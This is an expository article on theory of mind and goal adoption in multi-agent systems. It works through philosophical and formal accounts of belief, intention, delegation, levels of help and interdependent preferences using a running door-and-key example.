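# Theory of mind and goal adoption in multi-agent systems

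## Beliefs and goals attributed to another agent

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to another agent and to reason with them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* whether an ape has this ability. They called it a theory because nobody observes another's mental states directly and because the attributions can be used to predict behaviour. Psychologists have since studied the ability in children and other animals, and computer scientists have tried to build it into programs that work alongside people or other programs. A multi-agent system is any setting in which several agents act and the result for each depends on what the others do, such as an auction or a warehouse shared by robots.

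An agent can use its beliefs about what another agent wants to predict that agent's behavior, and it may also come to want the same thing or the opposite. Goal adoption means coming to have a goal because one believes another agent has it. This is fairly easy to describe when only one agent adopts the other's goals, but harder when both do.

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Bob is standing in a corridor and wants a door opened. He believes the key is on his ring, but it is hanging in the office downstairs. Ann is watching, and she knows both where the key is and that Bob thinks he has it.

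### Agents, beliefs and goals

An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be false, as Bob's is. Probabilistic models replace yes-or-no beliefs with probabilities, so Bob might assign a probability of 0.95 to the key being on his ring.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is disposed to bring about. This definition is close to the action-based theory of desire, the most widely held one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In a more careful version of that theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will probably bring it about. This version covers cases where the belief is false. When Bob pushes the wrong key into a lock, he does nothing to open the door, but his action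 still shows that he wants to open it, given that he believes the key will work.

The dispositional theory of desire has a known problem. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, becomes liable to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure or to what seems good. But in a field that includes robots and software, dispositions are the workable choice, because one can check what a program does across many situations and has no comparable way to check what pleases it.

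The belief–desire–intention model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, and programmers later turned it into a design for software agents. Most agents want more than they can act on, so the model adds intentions, which are goals the agent has committed to. An agent with an intention sticks with its plan and builds further plans on it. For example, Bob may want the door opened and also want to be at home in bed. Once he commits to getting the door opened, he starts to plan around that goal.

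Decision theory packs all this into two functions. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and a probability function P holds its beliefs. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. A goal, in these models, is whatever U ranks highly.

### What Ann's model of Bob can change

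Suppose Ann's recognition of Bob's false belief changes only her prediction of what he will do and leaves her own wants and actions unchanged. She expects him to try his keys, fail and look puzzled. If she had overlooked his false belief, she would have expected him to go downstairs.

An agent can change her plan because of what she expects another agent to do, while keeping the same goal. Suppose she is carrying a ladder to the far end of a corridor and expects Bob to block the way for a while. She takes the other staircase, but she still wants the ladder at the far end.

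Suppose Ann has a form that needs Bob's signature, and she believes he won't sign anything until he is inside the room. She then wants the door opened so that she can get the signature. This goal is instrumental, and she has it because she believes Bob wants the door opened too.

In the final case, there is no form, but Ann still wants the door opened, simply because Bob does. This is a terminal goal, one that she has for its own sake. Ann has taken on something of Bob's only when she has the instrumental or the terminal goal, though there are other kinds of adoption.

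Plans and instrumental goals need to be distinguished carefully, because every plan brings instrumental goals with it. Ann, with her ladder, now wants to reach the other staircase. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) makes the same point with a robot that has to fetch coffee and so also intends to get the beans, run the machine and keep itself from being switched off in the meantime. Adoption depends on whether Ann has come to want what Bob wants, which is for the door to open.

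Under their definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect. The same test shows whether Ann is walking downstairs to get the door opened. She is if she would turn back were a caretaker about to open it anyway, but not if she would carry on because she was going to lunch.

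Ann wants the door open, but this goal could be instrumental or terminal. It is terminal if she would still pursue it when it no longer served anything else she wants. Suppose the open door would serve only to get a form signed, and somebody else signs it. If Ann still goes for the key, her goal is terminal. Doris, Stich, Walmsley and Schulz argue in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* that some desires must be terminal, or "ultimate". A desire for espresso and a belief about where to get it produce a desire to go to the bar on Main Street, which produces further desires in turn. If every desire came from an earlier one in this way, the chain would run in a circle or back without end.

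The test can miss a weak motive. Suppose the signature is worth 10 to Ann, the effort of the walk subtracts 2, and the open door is worth v to her in itself. With the form in play, fetching the key yields 8 + v against 0 for staying put, so she goes. Without the form it yields v − 2, so she still goes if v is 3 but stays if v is 1, although she does care a little about the door. Her staying proves only that v is no more than 2. The clean version of the test avoids this by putting the key at her feet, where picking it up takes no effort. Mixed motives are common. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and who would keep the money if she got only one of the three.

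We must also apply the test to the world as Ann believes it to be. If she hasn't heard that somebody else signed the form, we can't infer anything about terminal goals from her trip downstairs.

Deciding what counts as "anything else she wants" is harder. Suppose Ann's ultimate desire is for Bob's well-being, which is what altruism means on the standard philosophical account. Then opening the door is a means to that end, and under the test it counts as an instrumental goal. She would drop it if she learned that there was a wasps' nest behind the door. If she had adopted the door's being open as a terminal goal, she would still have some reason to open it. The same problem arises in the utility formula. Ann's prediction, her plan and her instrumental goal all enter through P, while a new terminal goal looks like a change in U. But if U already ranked "Bob gets whatever he wants" highly, then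 learning that Bob wants the door open changes only P. Whether Ann has acquired a new terminal goal therefore depends partly on how one wrote down her old ones.

Research on agent modelling in AI has mostly aimed at prediction. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction about the modelled agent, chiefly to improve the modeller's decisions. The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) was trained on observations of agents with false beliefs, and it too could predict only what those agents would do.

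Some planners also use the other agent's beliefs to decide how to help. In *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019), a commuter with a panic disorder avoids crowded buses and plans to walk to work because she believes the alternative bus is crowded too. The helper knows that it is fairly empty and tells her so. A helper that assumed she shared its beliefs would have put her on the crowded bus. The robot in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) tells a person that a belief is false only when the belief affects the task. Similarly, Ann can fetch the key or just tell Bob that it isn't on his ring. Both planners start with a given task, though, and don't address how an agent comes to have a goal.

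Premack and Woodruff faced the problem of distinguishing predictions from wishes at the start of research on theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, films of a person in difficulties and let her choose among photographs. When an actor was struggling to get out of a locked cage, she picked the key. They noted that her choice might reflect what she thought the actor would do, what she thought he should do, or what she would like to see him do. So they filmed a set of problems twice, once with her favourite trainer and once with a man for whom she showed no affection, and offered her a photograph of success and one of failure or mishap. She picked success in all eight trials for the trainer and in two of eight for the other man. She might simply have liked some pictures better than others, but in a later run that roughly controlled for this, she chose a bad outcome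 for the disliked man in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten outcomes fitted the problem in the film.

This evidence comes from one animal and a few dozen trials, and as Premack and Woodruff themselves said, choosing a picture of a man under a heap of cement blocks is very different from putting him there. Still, Sarah attributed the same goal to both men and seemed to want opposite outcomes for them. Similarly, Ann might want the door to stay shut *because* Bob wants it open, and she might want that for its own sake.

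### When Bob models Ann

Suppose Bob, who has so far paid attention only to the lock, notices Ann hurrying downstairs. He infers that she thinks the key is in the office. Since he believes it is on his ring, he may conclude that she is wrong and call after her not to bother. Or he may suspect that she is right and check his ring. If Ann foresees either reaction, she can avoid the walk by speaking first.

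The order of a belief is the number of nested attributions in it. Ann uses first-order theory of mind when she believes that Bob wants something, and second-order when she believes that Bob believes she wants something. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with a practical second-order case, a robot that should move so that an onlooker can tell what it is trying to do. The onlooker needs only a first-order model of the robot, but the robot has to estimate how its movements look to the onlooker, who may see less than the robot does or see something different. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports a similar argument that one-way, first-order models are not enough when people and AI systems model each other, and that each side needs at least a second-order model.

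When two agents model each other, each agent's goals can depend on the other's, and the resulting goals may not be well defined. Suppose Ann wants the door open exactly if Bob does, and Bob wants it open exactly if Ann does. We can check whether such goals are consistent by looking for a fixed point. A fixed point of a rule f is an input A that the rule returns unchanged, f(A) = A. Here the rule takes a pair of goals, one for each agent, and returns what each would want given the other's. It has two fixed points, one where both want the door open and one where neither does, and the rule doesn't determine which one holds. Now suppose Ann wants the door open exactly if Bob does not, while Bob still wants it open exactly if Ann does. If Ann wants it open, then Bob does too, so she doesn't. If she doesn't want it open, then neither does Bob, so she does. The rule therefore has no fixed point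 if each agent must either want the door open or not.

The second question is where the nesting of attributed beliefs and knowledge stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown. She glares at him, and he says it was his fault. Both already knew that, but he wants her to know that *he* knows, and further reasoning on each side adds more levels. People have trouble with such nesting, and Premack and Woodruff estimate that it becomes uncomfortable at about four embeddings. It causes no difficulty if the depth is fixed in advance. *EnactToM* (2026), a set of test tasks for embodied agents, includes the goal that one agent should know that another knows a bowl is on a table. A compiler turns each layer of knowledge into a plain fact, and an ordinary planner can then look for a solution, such as having the second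 agent send a message. This leaves open what is lost by limiting the nesting to a finite depth.

The alternative is common belief, which covers all the levels at once. A proposition is common belief among some agents if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Suppose Bob has discovered, without Ann knowing, that the key is not on his ring, and has guessed that it is downstairs. Ann also believes it is downstairs, but she thinks Bob still believes otherwise, so this is not common belief. It becomes common belief if she tells him face to face, "The key is downstairs," provided that each trusts the other to have heard, understood and accepted it, and each takes the other to reason in the same way. Common *knowledge* would also require that the key is in fact downstairs. David Lewis, the philosopher who gave the first full analysis of the idea,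 later regretted calling it knowledge, since nothing guarantees that what the agents believe is true.

Nobody can work through infinitely many beliefs one at a time, so Lewis required only that agents have *reason* to believe each level, whether or not they actually do. The logician Jon Barwise, building on Gilbert Harman, instead defined common knowledge of E circularly, as a situation X in which everyone knows both E and that X obtains. This makes X a fixed point of the rule that takes X to "everyone knows E and X". The rule has more than one fixed point. A contradiction is trivially one, since nobody can know a contradiction, so Barwise's definition takes the largest fixed point, which includes all the others.

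The third question is whether each agent's model can contain the other. Ann's model of Bob has to include Bob's model of Ann, which has to include her model of Bob, so the definition is circular. Such a definition may describe the model without giving anyone a way to compute with it. And if Bob reasons as well as Ann does, predicting what he will do may use up all her capacity for reasoning before she starts deciding what to do herself.

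## Adopting another agent's goal

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, partly in work with Rosaria Conte, put goal adoption at the centre of a theory of social action. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, requires that the adopter x come to have y's goal p *just because* x believes that y has it. In symbols,

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, BEL(x, Goal(y, p))).

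BEL(x, …) means that x believes what follows. R-Goal is a relativized goal, which x holds on the condition given in the last argument. This condition determines both when x adopts the goal and when x drops it. For example, Ann wants the door open because she believes Bob wants it open, and she stops wanting it open when she believes he no longer does.

Castelfranchi found it remarkable that an agent driven by its own goals can take on a goal from outside, and he described four layers in the agent that does so. When Ann adopts Bob's goal of having a door open, the top layer is her motive, which may be selfish or kind. Below it is the goal that Bob *obtain* the open door, then the goal that the door be open, and finally the intention to go downstairs for the key. The second layer differs from the third because the door could open tomorrow, after Bob has given up and gone home for good, and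 he would not have obtained what he wanted. Adopting a goal does not have to lead to action. Ann may want the door open for Bob's sake but stay where she is because she thinks a caretaker is on the way.

### Wanting the same thing for another reason

Suppose Ann wants the door open because she left her umbrella in the room, and she knows that Bob wants it open too. This is a coincidence of goals, because she would want it open whatever Bob wanted. The definition is harder to apply when the umbrella and Bob's wish would each be enough to make her want the door open. She would then still have the goal if either reason were removed, so she doesn't want the door open "just because" Bob does. It seems better to treat her as having two goals with the same content, one that ends when she has her umbrella and one that ends when Bob loses interest.

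Imitation is harder to tell apart from adoption in the corridor, because everyone can use the same open door. The difference is clearer on a train where Bob wants the window seat. If Ann imitates him, she wants the seat for herself and becomes his rival. If she adopts his goal, she wants Bob to have it. Castelfranchi lists imitation among the ways of *learning* instrumental goals and keeps it separate from adoption.

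Castelfranchi counts following an order as goal adoption if the agent could disobey and has some motive for complying. He doesn't count a robot pursuing a target that an engineer wrote into it, because the robot has no choice. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* builds on a model of a different kind of obedience, in which an agent takes on a goal when somebody requests it and stays committed unless the requester cancels. The agent needs no belief about what anyone wants. If Bob asks for the door to be opened, then loses interest and forgets to say so, the obedient agent still tries to open it, whereas an agent that had adopted Bob's goal would stop once it noticed he had lost interest.

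Influence is broader than any of these. Bob influences Ann's goals if he tells her that her umbrella is in the room, but the goal she then forms is her own, and she would keep it even if he changed his mind. *Social Mental Shaping* (Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman, 2001) describes an agent that takes on the role of secretary, and with it the goal of fulfilling the boss's goals, while nobody holds the post of boss. By Castelfranchi's definition, the secretary is ready to adopt the goals of whoever becomes boss but hasn't adopted any yet, because there is no y to have beliefs about.

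### Motives and delegation

Castelfranchi classifies goal adoption by the adopter's ultimate motive. In terminal adoption, which he also calls altruistic and thinks is rare, Ann opens the door purely for Bob's sake. He illustrates instrumental adoption with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. A shopkeeper has to work out what the customer wants and actually aim to supply it, but doesn't have to care about the customer. In the corridor example, Ann might fetch the key because Bob has promised to carry her ladder in return.

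Cooperation, in Castelfranchi's strict sense, requires two agents to depend on each other for a single goal. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a piano out of the room, but only Ann can get the key from the office, and only Bob is strong enough to turn the stiff lock. Ann already has the goal of moving the piano, so the goal she adopts from Bob is that the key be upstairs. She adopts it because he is relying on her for the key and she is relying on him for the lock. Castelfranchi concedes that this could be classed as instrumental adoption, but the incentive to defect is different. In the exchange, once Bob has carried the ladder, Ann does better by leaving without fetching the key, whereas here the piano would stay where it is if she left. This holds only while each is indispensable. If Bob could force the door by himself with an hour's work, Ann could leave him to it and still get the piano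 moved.

Computer scientists have written specifications in which an agent needs a motive to adopt another agent's goal. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) describes an autonomous agent as having motivations, such as hunger or curiosity, each with a strength. The agent adopts another's goals only if no other set of goals that it knows of would serve those motivations better. A cup, which cannot refuse, is treated as adopting the goal of holding tea when someone pours tea into it. A colleague asked to help move a table can refuse, and can also drop the goal later if the person who asked harms him.

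In Luck and d'Inverno's theory, Ann's motivations could include concern for Bob, so she doesn't have to get something in return for helping him. The theory's gap is that when an agent adopts a goal, the formal operation adds it to the agent's set of goals without recording whose it was. If Bob loses interest in the goal, Ann drops it only if doing so happens to serve her motivations best.

Delegation is the counterpart of adoption on Bob's side. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, say that he delegates when he includes an action of Ann's in his own plan. Suppose he has found out that the key is missing. In weak delegation, he sees her heading for the office, expects her to come back with the key, and waits, without any request or agreement. In strict delegation, he asks her to bring him the key and she accepts,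 and they then mutually believe that she is committed to him to do so.

Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) turned a similar contrast into two theorems in *Delegation and mental states*. If Bob delegates passively, he wants Ann to open the door but thinks she may well do it without any prompting from him, so he doesn't *intend* her to open it. If he delegates actively, he believes she won't open it unless he does something, so he does intend her to. Delegation and adoption can also occur separately. Bob may count on Ann to open the door when she is only going to lunch and hasn't adopted his goal, and Ann may adopt Bob's goal when he has no idea that she is there.

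### A goal that lasts as long as Bob's

Castelfranchi's formula does not specify what it takes to keep a goal on a condition. Cohen and Levesque provide the logic for this in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), where they set out to define exactly when an agent may give up a goal. They start from the courses that history could take. BEL(x, p) means that p holds in every course that x considers possible. GOAL(x, p) means that p holds in every course that x has chosen, and x can choose only among the courses it considers possible. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ◇p means that p is true now or later, □p means that p is true from now on, and LATER p means that p is false now but true eventually.

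An achievement goal is something the agent wants to become true and believes is not true yet:

A-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p).

A persistent goal adds commitment. Before x stops having the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be:

P-GOAL(x, p) = A-GOAL(x, p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

To intend an action a is then to have a persistent goal of having done a, right after believing that one was about to do it:

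INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a)).

The question mark turns the belief into a test that must hold just before a begins. This test rules out accidental success. If the key drops off its hook into Ann's bag and she carries it upstairs without noticing, she has brought the key up but hasn't done what she intended.

These definitions are too broad. The chosen courses are all among those the agent considers possible, so anything the agent is sure of counts as a goal. Suppose Ann believes that Bob always gets what he wants. When she learns that he wants the door open, she becomes certain that it will open, and so has the achievement goal of an open door, even if she doesn't care about Bob or the door. She has this goal because she believes Bob has it, so the definitions count her prediction as an adopted goal. Requiring persistence excludes some of these cases, because Ann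 may lose confidence in Bob without ever concluding that the door is open or will never open. But if she stays confident to the end, the goal counts as persistent too.

Lorini and colleagues found a related fault in Cohen and Levesque's account of intending that something be the case. That account requires a persistent goal and, in every chosen course, some action by the agent after which the goal holds. Suppose someone wants a sunny weekend and also wants to go to a shoe shop on Saturday. In every course he has chosen, he goes to the shop and it is sunny afterwards, so the account absurdly implies that he intends it to be sunny. Lorini and colleagues replace the action clause with a belief that others will not achieve the goal without the agent. Someone who thinks he can't affect the weather then can't intend it to be sunny. Under the same condition, Ann doesn't intend the door to open if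 she is sure that Bob will manage alone, which fits Castelfranchi's view that one can adopt a goal and leave others to achieve it.

A plain persistent goal is no use for adoption, because Ann would have to keep at the door after Bob had lost interest. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version with an escape clause q:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p)).

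Here q is a reason for keeping the goal. It is usually another of the agent's own goals. For example, Ann is committed to fetching the key only as long as she wants the door open. But q can also be another agent's goal. If p is "the door is open" and q is GOAL(Bob, ◇p), Ann is committed to opening the door until she believes that it is open, that it never will be, or that Bob no longer wants it open.

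When must she actually stop? If she believes that the door is open, there is nothing left to achieve. If she believes that it can never open, she has to give up, because her goals must fit her beliefs. The case where she believes that Bob has lost interest is different. UNTIL guarantees that her goal lasts at least that long, and doesn't require it to end there. She *may* drop it. Castelfranchi's "until" is stronger, and to capture it we have to add a rule:

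BEL(Ann, ¬GOAL(Bob, ◇p)) → ¬GOAL(Ann, ◇p).

This rule is still too strict if she also has an umbrella in the room, since it would make her give up the goal of having the door open even though she has her own reason to want it open. The formulas also leave out the part of the definition about how the goal began. Someone who already wanted the door open could decide to keep wanting it only while Bob does, and would satisfy both formulas without having adopted his goal.

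### When somebody is wrong

Suppose Bob, a locksmith, is sorting his keys outside a door and doesn't mind whether it opens. Ann thinks he is locked out and goes to get the key. By Castelfranchi's definition, she has adopted a goal that Bob doesn't have, because the definition depends on what she believes he wants. She can open the door, but she can't achieve the higher-level goal of Bob getting what he wanted. The condition for dropping the goal also depends on her beliefs, so if Bob really was locked out but has since gone home, she remains committed while she thinks he still needs the key. Ann can also make the reverse mistake. If Bob steps away to take a phone call and she thinks he has changed his mind, she drops a goal that he still has. Levesque and colleagues describe two cars in a convoy that lose each other in this way, and they took it as a reason to define joint commitments, which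 neither side can abandon without telling the other.

Ann may also be wrong about the door. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent who concludes that a goal is impossible never changes its mind. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* removes this assumption. An agent still drops a goal that it believes is impossible, but it may take the goal up again if it learns that it was mistaken. So if Ann decides that the lock has rusted solid and later sees the caretaker turn it, she can take up her goal again. Because she adopted the goal from Bob, she should also check that he still wants to get in.

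It is less clear what she should do when the mistake is Bob's. In the original example he is wrong only about the means. Suppose he hands Ann his key ring and asks her to unlock the door with the brass key, which doesn't fit. Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help cover what she can do next:

- Literal help is to do exactly what he asked, which means trying the brass key and failing.
- Critical help is to get him the result by another route, here by fetching the right key from the office.
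- Overhelp goes beyond the request without changing his plan. It is no use until the door opens, but then she might also unlock an inner door that he will need next.
- Critical overhelp does both.
- Hyper-critical help neither follows the request nor delivers the whole result, and serves some other goal or interest that he failed to consider. She leaves the door shut because there is a wasps' nest behind it.

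Critical help seems right here, and it is ordinary goal adoption. Bob wants the brass key turned only because he wants the door open, and Ann has adopted his goal of opening the door instead of his goal of turning the key.

An agent's goal may itself rest on a mistaken belief. Suppose Bob wants the door open because he thinks his coat is in the room, and Ann knows that it is in the cloakroom. She could adopt the goal he has or the one he would have if he knew where the coat was. These options are closer than they sound. Bob already wants the coat, so Ann would still be acting on one of his goals if she brought it to him. But she may be wrong about his reasons. If his train ticket is also in the room, bringing him only the coat helps him less than opening the door would.

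Sometimes the other agent has no existing goal to adopt. Suppose there is a concert downstairs that Bob hasn't heard about, and if he knew of it he would forget the door and go. If Ann steers him to the concert, she is acting on a goal she predicts he would have, rather than adopting one he already has. Falcone and Castelfranchi count serving someone's unconsidered interests as a level of adoption, which is much broader than adopting "a goal that y has". They also warn that such help can lead to conflicts, because the helper may upset a plan that involves other people, be wrong about the results, or not be entitled to change the task.

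The obvious remedy is for Ann to tell Bob where the coat is, or that there is a concert, and then adopt whatever goals he has. If she can't reach him, the safest policy is probably to adopt the highest goal she is confident he has, and to act on what he would want if he knew only when the stakes are as high as with the wasps.

### Sixteen ways to respond to a proposal

So far Ann either takes over Bob's goal or doesn't, but people often do something in between. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, formalised a family of responses taken from the Elementary Pragmatic Model, a tool psychiatrists developed for family therapy. In their example, two friends, Fred and Barney, could play cards, watch a film, have tea in the garden, or go out. Fred would like to watch the film or play cards. Barney proposes the film or tea.

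The options Fred wants and those Barney proposes can be drawn as two overlapping circles, which gives four regions. In this example, each region holds one option. The film is in both circles, cards only in Fred's, tea only in Barney's, and going out in neither. A rule, or "relational style", determines for each region whether its options belong to Fred's goal after the conversation. Each of the four settings is yes or no, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Each rule has a four-digit code, which gives the settings in the order neither, Barney only, Fred only, both. With ψ₁ as Fred's original goal and ψ₂ as Barney's, five of the rules work out as follows.

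| Rule | Code | New goal | What Fred now wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, sharer | 0001 | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | the film |
| F3, maintainer of his own world | 0011 | ψ₁ | the film or cards |
| F5, acceptor of the other's world | 0101 | ψ₂ | the film or tea |
| F8, acceptor of what is in neither world | 1000 | ¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂ | going out |
| F10, anti-other | 1010 | ¬ψ₂ | cards or going out |

Under F10, Fred opposes Barney's suggestions so strongly that he gives up the film, which he wanted himself. F8 also looks perverse, but it describes people who argue about two restaurants and end up at a third. Psychologists have linked the rules that admit options from neither circle to creativity. In the first row, the sharer ends up with the film only if the pair are going to do just one thing. Fred's goal is that they will *at some time* watch the film or play cards, and Barney's has the same form, so cards at eight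 and tea at nine would satisfy both.

De Giacomo and Lespérance embed the rules in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions and every action leads to a new situation. Fred's goals have different levels of priority. Doing some activity has high priority, and the film or cards, as a way of achieving that, has lower priority. When Barney makes his proposal, Fred drops the lower goal, unless he is following F1, F2 or F3, which only keep or narrow it. He then looks for the most specific goal above it that is compatible with what Barney wants, and adopts the revised goal under that one, with the same priority as the goal he dropped. This is why Fred goes out under F8 instead of sulking at home. He has rejected the film, cards and tea but still wants to do something. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that Fred always ends up with the revised goal among his desires,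 and that he becomes committed to it if it fits with his higher-priority commitments.

The model makes two strong assumptions: whatever an agent knows is true, and all actions are public, so an agent learns of every action as it happens. Dropping and adopting goals also count as actions. If all this held for Ann and Bob, Bob couldn't lose interest in the door without Ann knowing, and Ann couldn't mistake a locksmith for a man locked out. The model therefore excludes the cases that make adoption difficult.

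F0, F3, F12 and F15 certainly don't describe adoption, because they give the same result whatever Barney proposes. F0 leaves Fred with no goal at that level, F3 with his own, F12 with everything he didn't want before, and F15 with no preference. One test for the other rules is whether Fred comes to have Barney's goal, in the sense that everything he now wants would satisfy Barney. To pass, a rule must have a zero for both regions outside Barney's circle. Apart from the empty F0, only F1, F5 and F4 do, and under F4 Fred wants only the tea. F2, F8 and F10 give Fred a goal that excludes everything Barney proposed. The remaining six give him a goal that includes some things Barney proposed and some he didn't. F7, for example, leaves Fred happy with the film, cards or tea, so he will put up with Barney's tea but hasn't come to want what Barney wants.

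Even F5 does not meet Castelfranchi's definition. Its input is a proposal, and Barney might propose tea out of politeness without wanting it. Fred's new goal also depends on his own higher goal of doing something that evening, not on Barney's wanting tea. If Barney stops wanting tea, nothing in the model makes Fred drop the goal. The rule is also given without a motive, though De Giacomo and Lespérance would like to extend the model to explain how an agent selects such a rule. They have formalised goal change in response to another agent. To turn this into adoption, one would have to replace the proposal with a belief about Barney's goal and make Fred's new goal relative to that belief, as with Ann's persistent goal.

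Earlier experiments cited by De Giacomo and Lespérance suggest that people use all sixteen rules, most often F3 and F1. If so, people usually keep their own goal or look for the overlap with the other person's, and adopting the other's goal entirely is the exception. Nobody has measured how often people switch from one rule to another. Under the rules, Barney's proposal also stays fixed while Fred decides, but Barney may be revising his goals in response to Fred's.

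## When each agent's preferences depend on the other's

The rules for Fred and Barney work on goals, which an outcome either satisfies or doesn't. Economists usually give an agent a full ranking of outcomes instead and ask how one agent's ranking changes with another's. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, study the case where only one agent's preferences depend on the other's. A parent who knows exactly what her child prefers makes a choice that affects them both.

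They represent the parent by a preference function A, which takes the child's preferences as input and returns her own. If ≽ is the child's ranking of the options, A(≽) is the ranking she acts on when she deals with that child. A conformist parent copies the child's ranking, so A(≽) = ≽. A contrarian parent reverses it. An egocentric parent has the same ranking whatever the child wants. There are also compromises, such as the Borda rule from voting theory, which adds the points each option gets for its place in the parent's ranking and its place in the child's.

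The Borda rule starts from the parent's own ranking of the options. Dziewulski and Woźny call this ranking her core preferences, and they identify it from pairs of options between which the child is indifferent. If she follows a single ranking on all such pairs, whichever child she faces, that ranking is what she would want if she had nobody else to think about. A conformist parent is indifferent whenever the child is, so her core preferences are indifference among all options.

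On their definition, one parent is more altruistic than another if the child likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's, whatever the child's preferences and whatever options are available. A parent is altruistic if she is more altruistic than an egocentric parent with the same core preferences. Their main theorem is that a parent is altruistic exactly when she obeys the Pareto principle, which means she prefers x to y whenever her core preferences and the child's preferences both favour x over y.

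This requirement is weak. It leaves open what she does when their preferences conflict, which is when altruism requires her to give something up. The egocentric parent also meets it, because the comparison allows ties and her choices are being compared with themselves. The comparative notion is more informative. For example, a parent who doubles the child's points in the Borda count is more altruistic than one who counts both rankings equally.

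### Two preference functions at once

Dziewulski and Woźny leave two-sided interaction for future research, so the following derivation is not theirs, though it uses only their definitions. Suppose Ann has a preference function A and Bob has a preference function B. Their rankings are consistent with each other, and form a fixed point, if applying A to Bob's ranking gives Ann's and applying B to Ann's ranking gives Bob's.

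If Ann and Bob are both conformists, both conditions require their rankings to be equal. Any shared ranking works, and the rules don't determine which one they have. If Ann is a conformist and Bob a contrarian, her ranking equals his and his is the reverse of hers, so the ranking must be its own reverse. Whenever x is at least as good as y, y must also be at least as good as x. The only such ranking is total indifference. In the door example, Ann and Bob had no consistent goals when one wanted what the other did and the other wanted the opposite. Here they can have consistent preferences, but only if they are allowed to be indifferent between all options.

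An egocentric agent removes the problem. If Bob's ranking never changes, Ann applies her rule to it once and that's the end of it.

Two moderate altruists don't always do better than the extreme types, even though each has core preferences to fall back on. Suppose Ann and Bob can see a film or have tea. Ann's core preference is for the film, Bob's is for tea, and both use the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If Bob wants tea, Ann's totals are 2 + 1 for the film and 1 + 2 for tea, so she is indifferent. If Ann is indifferent, she gives both options 2 points, and Bob's core preference decides for tea. So "Ann indifferent, Bob wants tea" is a fixed point. By the same arithmetic, so is "Bob indifferent, Ann wants the film". One of them has to become indifferent for their preferences to be stable, but the rules don't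 determine which. If they start from their core preferences and revise at the same moment, both become indifferent, then both return to their core preferences, and the cycle repeats forever.

The relational styles behave in similar ways when both friends use them. Let Fred and Barney each treat the other's current goal as the proposal and revise at the same time. If both accept the other's goal (F5), they swap goals in every round and never agree, unless they agreed at the start. Two sharers (F1) settle immediately on the overlap. An acceptor facing somebody who is anti-other (F10) goes round in a circle. Here Fred is the acceptor and Barney rejects whatever Fred wants:

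| Round | Fred wants | Barney wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | film or cards | film or tea |
| 1 | film or tea | tea or going out |
| 2 | tea or going out | cards or going out |
| 3 | cards or going out | film or cards |
| 4 | film or cards | film or tea |

After four rounds they are back where they started. No other starting point would have led to a fixed point, because that would require a set of options equal to its own complement, which is impossible.

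Taking turns resolves some of these cases. If the two acceptors take turns, Fred adopts Barney's goal and Barney has nothing to change, so they agree after one step. Taking turns also works for the two Borda altruists, because whoever moves first becomes indifferent and the other keeps his or her own preference. It doesn't help the acceptor and his opponent, because no agreement between them is possible.

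### Adding a private utility

The most common economic model avoids many of these troubles by letting each agent care about the other by degrees. Let u be Ann's private utility, meaning how well an outcome serves her before any concern for Bob, and let v be Bob's. Let U and V be their overall utilities. Each adds a share of the other's overall utility to their own private one:

U = u + aV
V = v + bU

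The weight a is how much Ann cares about Bob, and b is how much he cares about her. A negative weight stands for spite. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U = u + av + abU, and so, provided that ab is not 1,

U = (u + av) / (1 − ab)
V = (v + bu) / (1 − ab).

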